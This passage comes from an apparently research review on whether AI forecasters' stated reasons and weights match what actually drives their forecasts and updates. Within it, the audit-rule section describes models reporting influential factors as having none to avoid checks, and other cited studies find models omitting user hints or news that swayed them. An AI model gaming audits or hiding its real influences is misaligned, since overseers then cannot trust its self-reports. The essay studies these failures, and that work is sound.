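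The models also scored each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive the difference between the options was. The highest-scored attribute matched the fitted one 61% of the time, about as often as the named attribute did. Some models gave scores above zero to attributes on which the two options were identical. GPT-5-mini did this nearly nine times out of ten with minimal reasoning, but almost never when it reasoned more. An identical attribute can't affect the choice, so these scores probably reflected what usually matters in such decisions. A forecaster could make the same mistake by scoring inflation highly because it usually matters to central banks, even if the current forecast barely depends on it.

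### Do explanations help predict what a model will do next?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answers to similar cases, which is close to what a reader of a forecast wants to know. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company, and to explain them. Other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the first model would answer a similar case that differed in one or two features. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations help people too, though how much depends on how the researchers construct the changed cases.

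Any sensible explanation might help, even from a model with no special knowledge of the one it is explaining. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations eliminated 35.9% of the errors and the substitutes eliminated 31.7%, roughly nine-tenths as many. This suggests that, in forecasting, another competent model's list of factors could provide most of the information that a model's own list gives about its next update.

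Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Importance scores under an audit

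If models can report their weights but do so unreliably, rewarding accurate reports might help. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the choice of which reports to check affects the incentive to be truthful. Five models answered questions and scored each factor in the question, such as a number in a maths problem or a paragraph of background text, from 0 (not important) to 1 (critically important). The researchers then changed each factor three times and treated how often the answer changed as the factor's true influence.

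Each report's score was 1 minus the average squared difference between stated importance and measured influence. The averages were 0.965 for maths problems, 0.783 for questions that require combining several paragraphs, 0.709 for questions about social bias, and 0.458 for yes-or-no questions that require common sense. A model could get at least 0.75 by answering 0.5 for every factor, since no such answer can be off by more than 0.5. On two of the four datasets, the models therefore did worse than an uninformative report would have. The high score for maths may not mean much, because changing almost any number in a maths problem changes the answer, so a model that called every number critical would probably do well.

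The poor scores are partly due to the measure. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers removed one supporting fact at a time. Removing a fact that is essential to the argument can leave the answer unchanged, because the model already knows the fact or can reach the answer another way. Strength and weight differ here as they did with the two causes of a rate cut. The researchers asked the model how important each factor was, which it could easily take to mean strength, but their test measured something closer to weight.

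Some of the measured influences are also debatable. In one question, Helen did badly on the maths part of an interview and John did well, and the model had to say who was good at maths. It answered John and gave gender an importance of 0. When the researchers changed the identity factor, the answer changed, so they counted this as hidden reliance on gender. But if the change swapped the two people, an unbiased model should have switched its answer to Helen.

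The study's main result concerns which factors to check when checking all of them is too expensive. An obvious rule is to check mostly the factors that the model calls important. Write *p* for the reported importance and *d* for the true influence. The expected penalty for one factor is then

chance of a check × [(*p* − *d*)² + noise]

The noise arises because three trials give only a rough estimate of *d*. If *d* is 0.5, the noise term is 0.083, so even an honest report is penalised whenever an auditor checks it. When the chance of a check rises with *p*, a model can avoid the penalty by reporting 0. An idealised agent that maximised its score under this rule reported 37% of factors as having no influence when they had some. When the chance of a check didn't depend on the report, the agent was truthful about every factor. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report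 made it truthful about 98% of the time.

Real models followed the same incentives when the researchers spelled them out. The models saw a menu of possible reports with the expected reward beside each, and they nearly always chose to report no influence under the first rule and the truthful report under the second. But the researchers had already worked out the truthful report from their own tests and put it on the menu, so the models only had to pick the option with the highest expected reward. When the researchers removed the rewards from the menu and described only the rule, the models chose the truthful report much less often.

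In a longer version, models wrote their own reports over many rounds, and the reports were more accurate when the checks didn't depend on what the reports said. But after each round, the models saw the measured influence of the factors that had been subject to a check, so they could have learned what the audit tended to find without coming to know themselves better. The experiments therefore show that a bad audit rule can make reports less accurate and that a better rule removes the reason to hide a factor, but not that any rule gives a model new knowledge of its weights.

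### From listed attributes to open forecasts

All of these experiments give the model its factors. The shopper's condo has five attributes, and the model only has to say how much each one matters. A forecaster also has to come up with the factors, and may leave out some that matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, for example, uses a prompt that has the model map the causes of an event itself. Forecast premises can also affect one another, as energy prices affect inflation, whereas a condo's ceiling height has no effect on its floor area.

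This objection is serious, but it treats finding the factors and weighing them as one skill. A tester can separate the two by giving the model a fixed briefing and a list of premises, then asking only for the weights. An incomplete list also doesn't necessarily make the weights on it wrong. Suppose the model lists inflation and the speech but leaves out the market price of a cut. It may still be right that its forecast would be 60 points lower if inflation weren't falling. The omission is a problem if the forecast follows the market price so closely that bad inflation news hardly moves it.

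In one respect, accurate self-reports may even be easier for open forecasts, because common sense will often help. *Self-Interpretability* used random weights to rule out that help, but in an open forecast the same knowledge of central banks shapes both the forecast and the model's account of it. Atkinson and colleagues found that, even before fine-tuning, every Qwen model except the smallest reported its weights better than chance, and they suspect common sense is the reason. Common sense stops helping when a forecast depends on something unusual, such as a detail in the briefing or a bank that has started to watch wages more than prices, and readers most need accurate self-reports in those cases.

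If this view is right, the inflation challenge should move the forecast more than the speech challenge on most questions, at least when the model gets a fixed briefing and the gap between the two weights is large. The ratio of the two revisions could still be well below six to one, since these experiments don't show that models report the sizes of their weights precisely. But if the two revisions were about equal across many questions, even with matched challenges and a placebo, it would be hard to argue that stated weights are informative for forecasts as well as for condos and refrigerators.

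## The view that stated weights do not describe what drives the forecast

Most published explanations of interest rate cuts put inflation first, and language models are trained on thousands of them. A model could therefore rank inflation above the speech without any information about how it reached 62%. On this view, when someone asks a model what its forecast depends on, the answer describes what central banks usually respond to, but the forecast may have come from a market price or the first article in the briefing.

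Such a list can still be useful, because the factors that influence central banks will often influence a good forecaster too. But any other competent model could have written the same list, and it will mislead readers whenever a forecast depends on something unusual or on something nobody would offer as a reason.

### Reasons written after the answer, and before it

When a model explains its earlier answer, it does a new computation with that answer as part of the input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation need not use whatever produced the answer, since the model could build a plausible explanation from the answer alone. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) raises the same possibility.

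Forecasting systems usually write their reasons before giving a forecast, so the reasons might at least help produce it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested how much they help by having Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting, answer open questions about future events without reasoning. On the main test set, the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning 67% of the time, and its stated confidence hardly changed. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it just 4% of the time.

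But the model had read the news articles before it gave its immediate answer, so it may already have taken a factor such as falling inflation into account. The result suggests that writing out the reasons contributes little to the forecast, though the reasons might still correctly describe what drives it.

A model might also be able to inspect its own state in ways that outsiders cannot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. One of the negative results it cites is from Song and colleagues, who found that models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their answers are) no better than they predicted other models'.

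### Cruxes named in advance

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* tests whether a model can say beforehand which premises its forecasts will disagree on. The forecasts covered 59 basketball games from March Madness, the American college tournament, and 15 Metaculus events, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. The researchers finished the basketball forecasts before the first game. A model wrote three scouting reports on each team, one each in the style of a traditional analyst, a statistician and a matchup specialist. Each rollout used one report per team, and the nine possible combinations gave nine rollouts per game. The Metaculus events had about 30 rollouts each, with separate web searches for every rollout.

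To find the cruxes, a model compared the nine rollouts two at a time (36 pairs) and listed the factual questions on which each pair differed, even if both had predicted the same winner. Separately, a model that hadn't seen any rollouts predicted what they would disagree about. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted disagreement was whether free throws would be decisive, while one actual disagreement was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

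Software then took up to 25 cruxes from each list and grouped those that were versions of the same question. The overlaps given earlier, 13% for the games and 40% for the Metaculus events, are the proportions of groups with cruxes from both lists. They need a baseline because a crux that matches no other is alone in its group and can't count as shared. To get one, the researchers kept the groups and shuffled the labels that recorded which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of two then contains both labels 51% of the time, and a group of three 77%. Averaged over the actual groups, shuffling gave overlaps of 39% for the games and 71% for the Metaculus events.

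The predicted cruxes overlapped with the real ones less than chance. This shows that the two lists were noticeably different, but it doesn't show that the predictions were worse than random ones. The chance baseline comes from shuffled labels, which represent two lists with the same mix of cruxes. A model that predicted the right mix would therefore score about the baseline, while one that wrote about the wrong sport would score zero. As a check, the researchers compared two random halves of the rollouts' own basketball cruxes, and these scored just above the baseline.

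Some of the difference was in the level of detail. About two thirds of the predicted basketball cruxes were general claims, such as that a team turns the ball over often, while 91% of the rollouts' cruxes included a specific value, such as a turnover rate of 12%. When the researchers asked for specific values, the model supplied them 97% of the time. The gap below the baseline then shrank from 25 points to 16, but only because the baseline fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%. The evidence also differed, with a season statistic, rank or record appearing for 75% of the rollouts' cruxes but only 11% of the predicted ones. This is what we would expect if the model can identify what usually decides basketball games but not what will drive its own forecasts.

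The design allows another explanation, because the rollouts read different reports. Two of them could disagree only because one report mentioned a statistic and the other didn't. A model that has read all the reports has little reason to name such a statistic as important. In the Metaculus test, the predicting model saw only the question, while the rollouts had found news such as the restructuring of Spirit Airlines, another budget carrier. That test also used GPT-5.4 to predict the cruxes of the much cheaper GPT-5-nano, so it didn't test self-knowledge.

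The better evidence for this view comes from swapping the models' roles. In the basketball test, a model was only about one percentage point better at predicting the cruxes of its own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts. Changing the model that extracted the cruxes shifted the gap by 6 to 14 points. If a list of cruxes fits another model's forecasts almost as well as the model's own, it mostly describes the game. However, both models were small and may have reasoned about basketball similarly.

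The more basic limitation is that a premise all the rollouts share can't be a crux, however much weight it carries. The study therefore shows that models are poor at predicting where their forecasts will differ, which is only loosely related to whether they can identify what their forecasts depend on.

The researchers also extracted cruxes from one finished rollout at a time. These cruxes fell only 6 points short of their baseline for the games and did not fall short for Metaculus. The prompt was nearly identical to the one used to extract cruxes from pairs of rollouts, so the similar wording probably helped. The result still suggests a variation on the challenge experiment, in which a tester shows the model a finished rollout in a separate conversation and asks for the weights there. If those weights predicted the updates much better, the model would have needed its written reasoning to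 identify what its forecast depended on.

### Cruxes that move the market

Dai and colleagues calculated CruxBench scores by comparing the main question's average market price in the 24 hours before and after each crux was settled. The best model scored 0.016 bits, equivalent to a move of about 7 points from a starting price of 50%. A randomly chosen moment scored 0.007 bits, or about 5 points, and the best moment in hindsight averaged 0.129 bits, or about 21 points. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

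The benchmark measures how relevant a crux is to the market, not to the model, so these low scores can't show whether models can identify what their own forecasts depend on. The scores don't show poor knowledge of the topics either, because each crux had to resolve within a 30-day window, and an event that turns out as everyone expected hardly moves a price. Different models proposed similar cruxes for the same question, with an average similarity of 0.75 out of a maximum of 1. This fits the idea of a shared story about the topic, but any two sensible texts about the same question would have a good deal in common.

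### What the written reasoning leaves out

A more direct test is to change what a forecaster reads and see whether its forecast changes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports such a test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a smaller model from the same family. The model answered 354 questions with the help of news articles and stated its confidence in each answer. The test removed one article at a time and averaged three runs with and without it. In 460 of the 1,303 comparisons, the model's confidence changed by more than 5 points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between reruns of the same prompt.

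Across all the comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in confidence and the change in reasoning was only 0.22. In the rate-cut example, removing the interview with the governors could lower the forecast from 62% to 54% but leave the rationale about inflation unchanged.

The 23% figure is uncertain because an average of three runs is noisy. If single forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier calculation of sample sizes, two averages of three runs would differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time, even if the missing article had no influence. With a standard deviation of 3 points, that would happen only 4% of the time. Some of the 107 cases may therefore be chance changes in confidence, with no influence for the reasoning to omit.

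The measure of reasoning is also crude. It compares words and sequences of characters, so it could miss a change to one decisive sentence or register random differences in wording as a change in reasoning. The stated confidence refers to whichever answer the model gave, so it may have changed because the answer changed.

The same forecaster acknowledged misleading evidence much more often when the researchers had added it. Claude wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster accepted the article's claims and cited it on 81% of the questions, mentioned it but resisted it on 15%, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 23%, because here another model judged whether the reasoning cited the article. But an added article with a striking claim probably stands out more than one of several ordinary articles. A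 challenge is also an added text, so a model will probably discuss it, whether or not its forecast moves by the right amount.

Models less often report influences that would be poor reasons for their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven frontier models on factual questions, adding a user's suggested answer and telling the models to finish by naming any information they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave that answer after seeing it, but at most once in four attempts without it. Nine of the models each reported relying on only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini reported relying on 71% of them, but also on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

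Zhou and colleagues score this by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing scores 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. In the same tests, crediting the suggestion whenever it matched the answer scored 0.76 to 0.89, although that rule can't distinguish an answer the model took from the suggestion from one it would have given anyway. In the rate-cut case, the equivalent failure would be for a model to adopt a user's hint that a cut is coming and then attribute its forecast to falling inflation.

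Training can reduce this problem. Zhou and colleagues removed the suggestions to see which ones had mattered, then trained models on final statements that reported the results. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. But a version trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting results from software tools, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learnt to credit either the user's suggestion or nothing. A forecaster trained to disclose its use of market prices might similarly fail to disclose its use of a poll.

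Models also favor respectable reasons when explaining hotel recommendations. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence on the models' choices, but at most 0.7% of their stated reasons mentioned it. Brand accounted for 2% of the influence, yet one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons. People often justify a hotel by its brand and almost never by its place on a list, so these results are consistent with the models repeating common justifications. Still, the attributes that models mentioned most tended to be the more influential ones, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. The gaps therefore matter much more when looking for a hidden influence than when identifying the main ones.

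### What the internal probes predicted

In the forecasting study, the researchers also trained probes to predict whether Eternis-Forecaster 8B's answers would turn out to be correct, without changing the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

One probe, which combined activations from across the text, was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 points for the probe and 9.3 for the stated confidence. When the stated confidence was 93%, for example, only 70% of answers were correct. But the probe was no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. A simple correction for overconfidence might therefore achieve much of the same improvement, so this result is only weak evidence that the activations held information missing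 from the stated confidence.

The researchers used another probe on the removed and added articles. Its estimate moved in the same direction as the stated confidence in 84% of the 1,792 cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, the two still moved in the same direction 79% of the time.

The probe indicates whether the model's confidence has risen or fallen, which a user can already see by comparing the two stated forecasts, so the researchers' term "lie detector" is too generous. It doesn't identify the article or premise responsible. It also uses the same runs that produced the forecasts, so a chance rise in confidence could appear in both the probe's output and the forecasts. Still, the finding suggests that a change can be visible in the activations but not in the reasoning. To check stated weights, a tester would need something more specific, such as a probe for whether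 the model believes inflation is falling, and would then have to alter that internal belief and see how far the forecast moved.

### Stated rankings against measured influence

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, counting different settings of the same model separately, to name the three factors that had most influenced a decision. In one task, the models chose one of 13 financial advisors for a client with 18 listed characteristics. In the other, they rated the risk of a prompt containing three or four suspicious passages from 1 to 5. Each task had 100 cases.

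The researchers then measured each factor's influence in two ways. Necessity is how often the decision changed when they altered or removed only that factor. Sufficiency is how often the decision stayed the same when they kept that factor and hid the others. Necessity is close to what a stated weight should measure, while sufficiency is closer to causal strength.

| | Choosing an advisor | Rating risk |
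|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models can't have misunderstood "influence", because the prompt told them to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether that factor alone would determine it.

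As this view predicts, the characteristics that models named most often across the whole advisor task were also the most necessary, with a correlation of 0.90, but within individual answers the correlation was only 0.35. The models' explanations seem to reflect what usually matters in choosing an advisor, not what mattered for the particular client. In the risk task, models most often named attempts to get around a model's safety rules, even though harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings.

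Part of the contrast is statistical, however, because the order of three factors, each tested three times, is a very noisy measure, while averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of the noise. Even a model whose stated weights were perfectly accurate would do better on the averaged comparison. The advisor task also left 15 factors unnamed, so there were many chances for one of them to outrank the weakest named factor.

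The necessity scores also include some general instability. When Pawar and colleagues replaced a suspicious passage with another that expressed the same kind of risk, the rating still changed about 31% of the time, whether the model had ranked the passage first or third. Small differences in necessity between factors may therefore not reflect how much each one matters.

More reasoning also made GPT-5.4 less likely to leave out of its lists a factor more sufficient than one it named. Between no reasoning and its highest reasoning setting, these omissions fell from 76% to 40% of advisor choices and from 25% to 3% of risk ratings. The order of the named factors improved less steadily. Such a large improvement would be a little odd if the lists were only general knowledge about advisors and risky prompts, though reasoning may have changed how the model made decisions rather than how well it described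 them.

### Predicting where an answer will change

A conditional probability is in effect a claim about what the model would forecast in a different situation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims. In one task, seven models used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's answer for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its answers switched. They then asked the model to change a case so that its answer would flip, and checked the changed case in a new conversation.

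The alterations worked 97% of the time on average, but they were usually much larger than necessary. In a similar task, the reasoning model o3 had to alter a house so that it would value the house at over $1.5 million. It chose the largest possible house 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small, and the success rate on the income task fell to 36%.

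Unstable answers don't explain the failures, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed alterations on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, because the reasoning models were almost perfect at calculating which of several cases was closest to the original. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if the task were about some other model. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. They suggest a plausible reason: standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

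In the rate-cut example, the model's numbers imply a forecast of 20% plus 60 points times the probability that inflation is falling, so the forecast should drop below 50% when that probability does. A model with the weakness found in this study would correctly predict that terrible inflation figures would take its forecast below 50%, but it might be far off about how bad the figures would need to be. This casts much more doubt on the six-to-one ratio than on the claim that inflation matters more than the speech. The models studied date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, although the more capable models in the study had no clear advantage.

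The main evidence against this view comes from a later study with the same first author, Mayne. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations did help to predict a model's answers to similar cases. The two studies are compatible, because an observer can often predict a yes or no without knowing exactly where the answer switches. The later study also found that, when the task was to judge someone's income, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every predictor if the person's education had changed, while changing sex or race made no difference. The researchers conclude that most misleading explanations came from difficulty in describing how the model used relevant factors, rather than from concealing social bias. That difficulty is a problem for forecasting because readers want to know about the relevant factors.

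Models' own explanations were also slightly more useful than those of other models, so the extreme version of this view, that stated weights contain no information about the model itself, is probably false. A moderate version, that most of the information is about the topic and only a little is specific to the model, is much harder to dismiss. A model could pass the challenge experiment on an ordinary question about interest rates using only common knowledge of central banks.

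An unusual question would be a better test. Suppose that, according to the briefing, the central bank will set rates by wage growth until the summer. A tester could ask the model for its weights, then challenge the wage figures and the inflation figures separately. If the forecast responds mainly to wages but the model still lists inflation first, its list describes central banks in general rather than this forecast. If the model also lists wages first, the list at least reflects what is different about this forecast.

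## The view that the fault lies in updating, not in the stated weights

A model could correctly report that its forecast depends mainly on inflation and still revise that forecast badly. Suppose that, after reading about the error in the rent figures, it lowers the probability of the inflation premise from 70% to 40%. Its conditional probabilities haven't changed, so the implied forecast is 44%, but the model writes 55%. On this view, the stated weights are sound, and the model makes its mistake when it converts the change in the premise's probability into a change in the forecast.

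In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured inconsistencies of roughly this kind in six models. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, then how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. They used Bayes' rule to compute an updated probability from these three numbers and compared it with the one the model gave when asked directly. The questions were about how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would accept it. The typical gap (the root mean square) was between 20 and 45 points, depending on the model.

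Gaps that large make faulty updating a serious possibility, but they don't show which number is wrong. The updated probability might be sensible and the conditional probabilities poor guesses. The models tested were also small or more than a year old. To support this view, we need evidence that models interpret new information correctly but then give the wrong updated probability.

### Reading the direction of new evidence

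The cleanest test of whether models update in the right direction is *Hearsay or Fact?* Each item has a scene, a statement about it, and an extra sentence that somebody wrote to make the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less likely. The model gives its probability for the statement with and without the extra sentence, in separate conversations.

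All 15 model setups moved their probabilities in the right direction on average. In the seven that the paper reports in most detail, which include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probability was 35 to 57 points higher after a strengthening sentence than after a weakening one. Between 5% and 16% of individual updates went the wrong way. The dataset records only which way each sentence should move the probability, so the study can't show whether the updates were the right size.

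Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found an even more regular response in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model read the records of intensive-care patients and estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. Zeng and Zhang then kept its earlier assessment fixed and changed only the new readings for breathing rate, blood oxygen and oxygen supply. The estimated risk rose in at least 97% of cases when the readings worsened and fell in 87% to 92% when they improved. When the new text only restated the old readings, the estimate stayed exactly the same in 97% of cases, so the model wasn't just reacting to extra text.

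The same model was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. It seems to have interpreted a drop in blood oxygen correctly without being able to forecast well, and this view depends on those two abilities being separable.

Results from real forecasting questions are much less tidy. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* introduces EvolveCast, a test built from 203 Metaculus questions. For each comment on a question, the researchers searched for news from the week before the comment and kept the article closest to it in meaning, which gave 1,613 question-article pairs. Six small models forecast each question without the news and then with it, and the researchers compared how much each model's forecast changed with how much the Metaculus crowd's did.

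The researchers scored the direction of each change separately from its size, as up, down or unchanged. The models matched the crowd's direction only 22% to 35% of the time. But when the researchers asked the models which way, if at all, the news should move the forecast, instead of asking for probabilities, the best model's score rose from 34% to 49%.

This is the result in EvolveCast that most favours the view, because the model's direct answers seem to reflect information about the news that its two probabilities don't. But the two larger models chose "still" very often when asked directly, which could also explain the improvement, since that answer scores well if the crowd often didn't move. We would need to know how often the crowd moved up, moved down or stayed still to tell how much of the improvement came from understanding the news.

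### Getting the size wrong

EvolveCast concludes that models revise too cautiously, but its evidence is thin. As *Hearsay or Fact?* points out, EvolveCast never directly compares the size of the models' revisions with the size of the crowd's. It reports the error between the two, typically 15 to 17 points, but not the error of a model that never revises. The models also often changed their forecasts when the crowd didn't, which excessive caution wouldn't explain.

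The comparison is also uneven. The crowd's change is measured from the day the question opened to the day of the article, so it can reflect months of news, while the models were given one headline. Showing the models every headline since the opening date didn't help, and two of the three models tested this way did worse. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to record a revision of 3 percentage points. All of them were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that now match professional forecasters.

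*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite fault. The researchers gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. They revealed up to 16 results from related experiments and compared the models' probabilities with the result of the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis.

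The researchers measured how much each update changed the model's log-odds and compared this with how much the actual log-odds of the hypothesis being true differed after updates of that size. The slope of the actual difference on the model's update is 1 if updates are the right size on average, and below 1 if the model overreacts. Every model had a slope below 1, from 0.13 for Qwen3 answering without written reasoning to 0.89 for a version of Qwen3 trained on the task by the researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in between. With a slope of 0.13, a result that leads the model to multiply its odds by 10 justifies multiplying them by only about 1.35.

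Random variation between answers would also push the slope below 1, so some of the apparent overreaction may be noise. Even so, the two studies do not justify assuming that language models generally revise too little. They used different models, kinds of evidence and standards (a crowd in one, experimental results in the other). Of these standards, only the experimental results could show whether an update was justified.

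Igoe and colleagues also provide the best evidence that judging how far to update is a separate skill. Their most accurate model, a classifier that outputs a number directly instead of writing it, had a slope of only 0.41. When they trained a classifier on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed well calibrated, but it became much worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. A model can therefore size its probabilities well without knowing much about the subject, and presumably it can also know the subject well but size them badly. However, exactly half of the hypotheses in each field were true, which the researchers acknowledge may have made calibration easier to transfer.

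Size can also depend on direction. These are the average changes in risk that Zeng and Zhang measured:

| Strength of the new readings | Patient worsening | Patient improving |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The response grew with the strength of the evidence in more than 97% of cases, in both directions. But bad news had more effect than good news. A risk that starts low has more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang allowed for this, the difference disappeared for subtle evidence but not for moderate or strong evidence.

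They treat the difference as a failure, though some of it may be clinically justified. Their readings worsen or improve by equal amounts, such as 7 points of blood oxygen, but equal changes needn't be equally informative. A fall from 96% to 89% is alarming, while a patient at 96% can improve by only 4 points. The rate-cut test should therefore compare challenges that push the forecast in the same direction. If the key factor is a reason to expect a cut and the minor factor is a reason to doubt one, a difference between the two responses might have nothing to do with the weights.

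### Rounding and framing

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, between 7% and 29% of the extra sentences, depending on the model, did not change the probability. Rounding is a likely reason. If a model rounds its forecasts to the nearest 5%, the 62% becomes 60%, the 44% that should follow the inflation challenge becomes 45%, and the 59% that should follow the speech challenge becomes 60%. The speech then appears to have had no effect. If the starting forecast were 63%, the same implied updates would appear as falls of 20 and 5 points, a ratio of four to one.

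Rounding errors largely cancel over many questions with different starting points, so they make individual ratios unreliable without pushing the average towards one. Extreme answers cause a more lasting problem, because a forecast already at 100% can't rise, whatever the model reads. In the seven setups, 14% to 42% of answers were at most 5% or at least 95%.

The study also asked models for five estimates, each with a weight, and averaged them. This made extreme answers less common and almost eliminated unchanged ones in most setups. The sentences that previously had no effect now moved the probability, sometimes in the right direction and sometimes in the wrong one. An unchanged answer can therefore hide a response, but the changes that show up on a finer scale may be mostly noise. Averaging also made one small model, OLMo-2, far less responsive, cutting its average movement in the right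 direction from 20 points to 6, while the larger models lost less than 4 points.

Small models give noisy answers. When the researchers repeated the same question, answers from the two models they ran on their own computers differed by an average of 8 and 10 points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Framing has a more systematic effect. Each sentence was presented either as something the model had learned or after the words "Someone said that". The "Someone said that" wording reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 setups. It is reasonable to move less on hearsay, but this wording also led to more moves in the wrong direction, which is harder to defend.

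In GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay reduced the effect of weakening sentences by a third, from 24.7 points to 16.5, but barely changed the effect of strengthening ones. Suppose a tester writes "an analyst says the rent figures are wrong" in one article and presents the doubts about the speech as plain fact in the other. A one-third discount would reduce the 18-point fall to 12 points and leave the 3-point fall unchanged, so the ratio would drop from six to four even if the weights were right.

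### Order and combination

A forecaster who reads the same ten articles in a different order should end up with the same forecast. Igoe and colleagues tested this by putting one compelling result in different places among nine uninformative ones. Position had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 gave the result slightly less weight when it came first, a difference of about 1.6 points for a forecast near 50%. The trained classifier showed the largest effect, about 6 points in favour of the first position. Effects of a point or two hardly matter for the inflation challenge, but 1.6 points is more than half of the fall that the speech challenge warrants.

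Another test measured how consistently models combine evidence. It paired a result that supported the hypothesis with a copy whose effect was reversed, and showed the model each one separately and then both together. If the two results are independent given the hypothesis, the change in log-odds from seeing both should equal the sum of the separate changes. GPT-5.6 Sol came very close to that sum. For a forecast near 50%, its average departure was equivalent to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5 and 35 for Qwen3 without written reasoning. Letting Qwen3 reason first reduced its departure by more than half on the log-odds scale.

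Independence is a strong assumption here, because two otherwise identical experiments with opposite results might lead a careful reader to distrust both. Still, that distrust can't account for 35 points. The gap between models is also large enough that a finding of faulty updating in one may not apply to another. At least in GPT-5.6 Sol, incoherent updating is not a promising explanation for a mismatch between weights and revisions.

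### Holding to the first view

A model may give too much weight to its own earlier forecast. Zeng and Zhang tested this by inventing the earlier risk estimate and keeping the patient's current data the same. Raising the invented figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. The increase was 24 points when the model predicted whether a patient would need drugs to support blood pressure.

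An earlier assessment can reasonably have some influence, since it might reflect something the current readings omit. But when the researchers gave eight models their own real earlier assessments, each model's average error increased, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warning Qwen3-8B that the earlier assessment might be wrong slightly reduced the assessment's influence but made the average error a little worse.

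He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a related problem in the reasoning itself. To check the martingale property, they fitted the line

revision = constant + M × initial probability

where M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero. If it is positive, high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on decisions about whether to accept academic papers. Another model read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured the claim.

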